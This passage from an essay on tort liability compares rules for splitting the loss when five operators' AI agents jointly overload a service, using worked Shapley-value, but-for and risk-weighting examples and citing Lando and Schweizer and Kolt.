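Suppose that, before the outage, A rewrites its agents so that each request puts half as much strain on the service. A still sends 40 units of requests, but they now strain the service only as much as 20 units did before. The total strain is 80, and the service still fails.

Under every rule in the table, A's precaution reduces what it owes only if the court weights requests by risk instead of just counting them. Under Rostron's proposed formula for products of unequal risk, A's weight is 40 × 0.5 = 20 out of a total of 80, so its share falls from 40 percent to 25 percent. Geistfeld's account of the DES cases supports weighting by risk, because he bases each defendant's liability on the risk it created and treats market share as only one possible measure of that risk.

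The weighting raises the other operators' shares. D's share rises from 10 to 12.5 percent, although D did nothing differently. D will object, but the increase is defensible because D's requests now make up an eighth of the strain.

A judge could also weight the units and then apply one of the other rules, sometimes with strange results. A's Shapley share would fall from 45 percent to 18.3 percent, while B's would rise from 20 percent to 43.3 percent. Under the levy, A's 20 units would no longer exceed the threshold, and B would owe the entire $100 million. B would also owe the full amount under the but-for test, because the strain without B would have been only 55. A's precaution would therefore make B the sole but-for cause, although B owed nothing under that test before the weighting.

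Weighting also requires evidence. For an overloaded database, the owner could replay a sample of each operator's requests on a copy of the system and measure the strain they cause. There is no equally simple way to measure how much better one model is than another at refusing to write fake reviews.

### Incentives under each rule

Economists long thought that the but-for test gave multiple parties enough reason to be careful, even though it could let them all escape liability. If each party expects the others to be careful, its own carelessness would determine whether the harm occurs, so it stays careful. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, agree that this can happen but show that a bad outcome can be just as stable.

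In the worked case, two firms can pollute a river. If both do, 100 fish die, and if only one does, 70 die. Each fish is worth one unit of money, and each firm could avoid polluting at a cost of 49. Both should avoid it, since that would cost 98 in total and prevent a loss of 100. But if each expects the other to pollute, the but-for test makes it liable only for the extra 30 fish. Paying 30 is cheaper than spending 49, so both pollute. The Shapley value averages the 70 fish that a firm would kill by itself and the 30 that it adds to the other's damage. Each firm would then owe 50 for polluting, slightly more than the 49 it would spend to avoid it, so neither pollutes.

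Whenever careful firms pay nothing and careless firms together pay the whole loss, no wasteful outcome is stable. The Shapley value and division by volume both meet this condition, so incentives alone give a judge little reason to prefer the Shapley value. The result doesn't cover a levy that careful and careless firms pay alike.

It also assumes that everyone can be made to pay. In the five-operator case, C has no money left to lose and E expects to remain hidden, so no rule gives either much reason to be careful. Joint liability covers the victims' loss by charging A, B and D more, but C and E still pay nothing.

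The but-for test does better when each added unit of emissions does more damage than the last. In another of their examples, two firms are each allowed to emit 10 units, but one emits 15 and the other 25, and the harm is the square of the total. The harm is 1,600, compared with 400 if both had complied. Removing the smaller firm's excess would reduce the harm by 375, and removing the larger firm's would reduce it by 975. Those reductions add up to 1,350, more than the extra harm of 1,200. If each added request slows a service more than the last, a judge may therefore be able to keep the but-for test.

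Operators could eventually build these incentives into the agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models agents that weigh their expected reward against the responsibility they may incur. Such an agent would use a crowded service less if it expected to be billed in proportion to its load. Under the but-for test, it would expect to owe nothing on the busiest days, when restraint matters most.

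### Small contributors

D sent a tenth of the load and would owe between nothing and $13.3 million, depending on the rule. It owes the most under joint liability, but its rate of $1.33 million per unit is the same as A's. Under the Shapley value, D pays about $1.17 million per unit, compared with $1.13 million for A and $0.80 million for B, and only E pays a higher rate. A small operator can pay a high rate per unit under this method if it is often needed to complete a sufficient group.

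D owes nothing under either the levy or the excess rule, but for different reasons. The levy exempts D because it is small, whatever the others did. If ten operators had each sent 10 units, all of them would have been exempt and the victims would have received nothing. The excess rule exempts D because it kept to its allowance. With ten such operators, the owner would have had to set allowances of about 5 units, so each operator would have exceeded its allowance and owed a tenth of the loss.

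The excess rule can still be unfair to someone slightly over the limit. C exceeded its allowance by 4 units and owes $8.5 million. If everyone else had kept to 11 units, A's excess would still have brought the service down, and so would B's, but C's would not have. Adding C's excess to any combination of the others' would therefore not have changed the outcome. Applying the Shapley value to the excesses would charge A and B half each and C nothing. Since C cannot pay anyway, the victims would then recover the full $100 million instead of $91.5 million.

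### Who could prevent the harm, and who can pay

All these rules divide the loss according to what each operator did. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, suggests considering instead each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. A judge would look at who had the safety test results, who could change an agent's design or operation, and who had the technical staff and the money.

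Kolt's reason is that companies could answer a criterion based on blame by pointing to their agents' autonomy. Ordinary agency law could make this worse. An employer's liability for a worker depends partly on how much control the employer has, so a company might escape liability by choosing not to control its agents. Asking what the company could have controlled removes that advantage.

In the five-operator case, no single operator could have prevented the outage. But suppose one developer's model ran both A's and B's agents. The developer could have reduced their load from 65 units to about 22, and the total to about 57, by making those agents send a third as many requests when the service was busy. The service's owner could have done even better by refusing requests as the load approached 60. The table leaves out both the developer and the owner because neither sent any traffic.

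Kolt's criterion doesn't produce percentages. It also gives weight to a company's wealth, which the California Supreme Court refused to do in *Brown* when it limited each drug maker to its own share. The criterion may be most useful for assigning the $25 million that C and E leave unpaid. The other rules put this loss either on the victims or on A, B and D, none of whom could have stopped C or E. A legislature could instead assign it to the developer or the service's owner, whichever was better able to limit the load. The victims would then recover everything, and D would still pay only $10 million.

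### Conditions that favor each rule

The best rule depends mainly on who is missing, what records exist and whether anyone set a limit beforehand.

| Rule | What a court or agency must know | Conditions that favor it |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | The harm with and without each operator | The load is only just over the limit, or damage accelerates as load rises |
| Several liability by share | Each defendant's load and the total | The harm is additive, and most contributors are known and solvent |
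| Joint liability | Who took part, and the solvent operators' shares | Many contributors are missing, and those left could have restrained them |
| Levy above a threshold | The loads of the large operators | A few large operators account for nearly all of the load |
| Excess over an allowance | Each operator's load and allowance | Someone set allowances in advance that add up to less than the capacity |
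| Shapley value | Every load, the exact capacity and who counts as a participant | There are few operators, and their sizes differ greatly |

Risk weights can improve any rule that uses loads, if someone can measure the risks at a reasonable cost. The victims' own fault requires a separate adjustment. If the service's owner sued over its own losses and had provided too little capacity, a court would first reduce the total for that fault and then divide the rest.

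In the five-operator case, which has a complete log and no allowances, dividing the loss by load is probably the easiest rule to defend. The figures come from the log, small errors in the estimated capacity don't affect them, and no operator can lower its bill by splitting into two companies. This rule still leaves a quarter of the loss unpaid, and the court would need a separate reason for deciding who bears that quarter. Having been able to limit the load is a better reason than being solvent. If the owner had published allowances beforehand, the excess rule would be better, because each operator could have known while its agents were running whether it risked having to pay.
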